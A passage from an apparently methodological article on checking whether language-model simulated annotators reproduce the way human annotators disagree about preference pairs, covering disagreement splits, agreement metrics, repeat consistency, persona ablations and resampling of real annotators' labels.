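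Nakamura and colleagues object that such corrections commonly assume each text has one right label. They propose calculating a range instead of a single corrected figure, using disagreement among language models as a proxy for the texts' ambiguity. This makes sense for political texts, where the texts that divide models tend to divide people too, but it is harder to justify for preference pairs. A researcher can also avoid the objection by estimating the share of people who prefer A, which doesn't require any pair to have a right answer.

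### Checking the pattern of disagreement

To check disagreement structure, a researcher could have 20 people each label the same 200 pairs and later relabel 20 of those pairs. This would take 4,400 labels and cost about $1,300 at the price the AlpacaFarm team paid. The researcher would randomly split the people into two groups of ten, then compare the first group with ten simulated annotators and with the second group. The comparison between the two groups of people shows how close a match to expect from the simulated annotators.

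The simplest check is to compare how many pairs split 10–0, 9–1 and so on down to 5–5 among people and in the pool. If people are unanimous on a quarter of pairs and the pool on three quarters, the pool disagrees too little. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the pool could have the right number of even splits but on different pairs from people.

The next check is whether the pool disagrees on the same pairs as people do. Ni and colleagues' VarCorr measures this, and their DistAlign measures how far apart the splits are. Both need a comparison between two groups of people as a baseline, because small groups measure splits poorly. The table shows the average VarCorr between two groups of people from the population in the earlier example, which splits 50/50 on half of all pairs and 90/10 on the rest.

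| People in each group | VarCorr between the groups |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.64 |

If ten simulated annotators scored only 0.2 against ten people from this population, they would be clearly worse than another ten people. With two in each group, 0.2 would be better than people typically score. The groups must be the same size because a larger pool has less random variation and can score higher for that reason alone.

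This limits what existing preference data can show. MultiPref allows only two groups of two annotators, and even the Community Alignment prompts that have ten annotators allow only two groups of five.

The researcher calculates how often every two annotators agree across the 200 pairs. If annotators differ only through random errors made at the same rate, and average agreement is 62.5%, about 95% of these agreement rates should fall within 7 percentage points of the average. A wider spread among people than in the pool suggests that the pool lacks people's lasting differences in taste or reliability. If each simulated annotator represents a particular person, it should also agree with that person more often than with other people.

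Average agreement between people is a useful benchmark but not a strict maximum. In the tutoring comparisons by Puech and colleagues, the model agreed with each researcher slightly more often than the two researchers agreed with each other. A consistent model can predict several people better than they predict each other, so high agreement with people does not show that the model reproduces their differences.

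Repeat consistency is the easiest figure to match without simulating people accurately, because a researcher can adjust a model's randomness until its answers change as often as people's do. It is therefore informative only alongside the other checks. Having 20 people repeat 20 pairs each would estimate human consistency with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or more if some people are much less consistent than others. The simulated annotators should see each repeated pair in a new conversation so that they can't copy their first answer.

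A researcher who adjusts the pool to improve any of these figures needs new pairs for the final check. Even a good match would apply only to similar prompts and people, and 20 people are too few to represent most populations.

### Comparing simulations with each other

Some checks involve no people. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used personas to test products and services in 12 industry case studies. In some of the studies, they switched the underlying language model or removed the persona descriptions to see whether the results changed.

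In one case, personas with different medical professions reviewed a patient's record for a clinical trial. The association between profession and what the reviewer prioritised was 0.928 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.063 without the persona descriptions. In another case, client personas judged changes to a contract. Removing the personas reversed the preference between versions, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

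These tests show that the personas strongly affected the results, but not whether the effects were realistic. An association of 0.928 means that profession almost determined the answer, which may be the kind of exaggeration Chen and colleagues found in survey responses. Similar results from several models would not rule this out, because the models could share the same stereotypes. Zhu and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test with people.

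### Resampling real annotators

Researchers can reuse the recorded choices of real annotators instead of inventing annotators. For example, they can create a panel of three by drawing three labels at random from a pair's four human labels. This preserves how divided people were on each pair and doesn't require annotator names. Omar and colleagues draw the human labels for their test this way.

Sampling labels separately for each pair loses the connection between one person's choices. Researchers have to sample people and keep all of each person's labels together to preserve who agrees with whom. This works well for DICES, where every rater judged every conversation.

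This check works much less well for MultiPref. It has about 10,000 response pairs, four labels per pair and 189 annotators, so any two annotators share only three or four pairs on average. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, and in PRISM no two people rated the same responses. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used, only four had the same annotators label every evaluated item.

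The method of drawing also matters when there are few labels. If a researcher draws from four labels and puts each one back before the next draw, two simulated annotators can get the same person's label, so on average they disagree only three quarters as often as two real people. Drawing without putting labels back removes this bias but limits the panel to four members.

The main limitation of resampled annotators is that they can judge only responses that people have already compared. Researchers can use them to test how a reward model performs with fewer labels, different annotators or a different way of combining votes. But checking whether users like a newly trained model's responses requires new human labels or a simulator that can predict them.

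Researchers could train a model on each person's past choices and use it to predict their choices between new responses. This again risks inventing preferences, but researchers can measure that risk by holding back some of each person's choices and testing the model on them. They should also exclude from training all comparisons that share a prompt or response with the test pairs, or the model may do well because it was trained on some of the same material.
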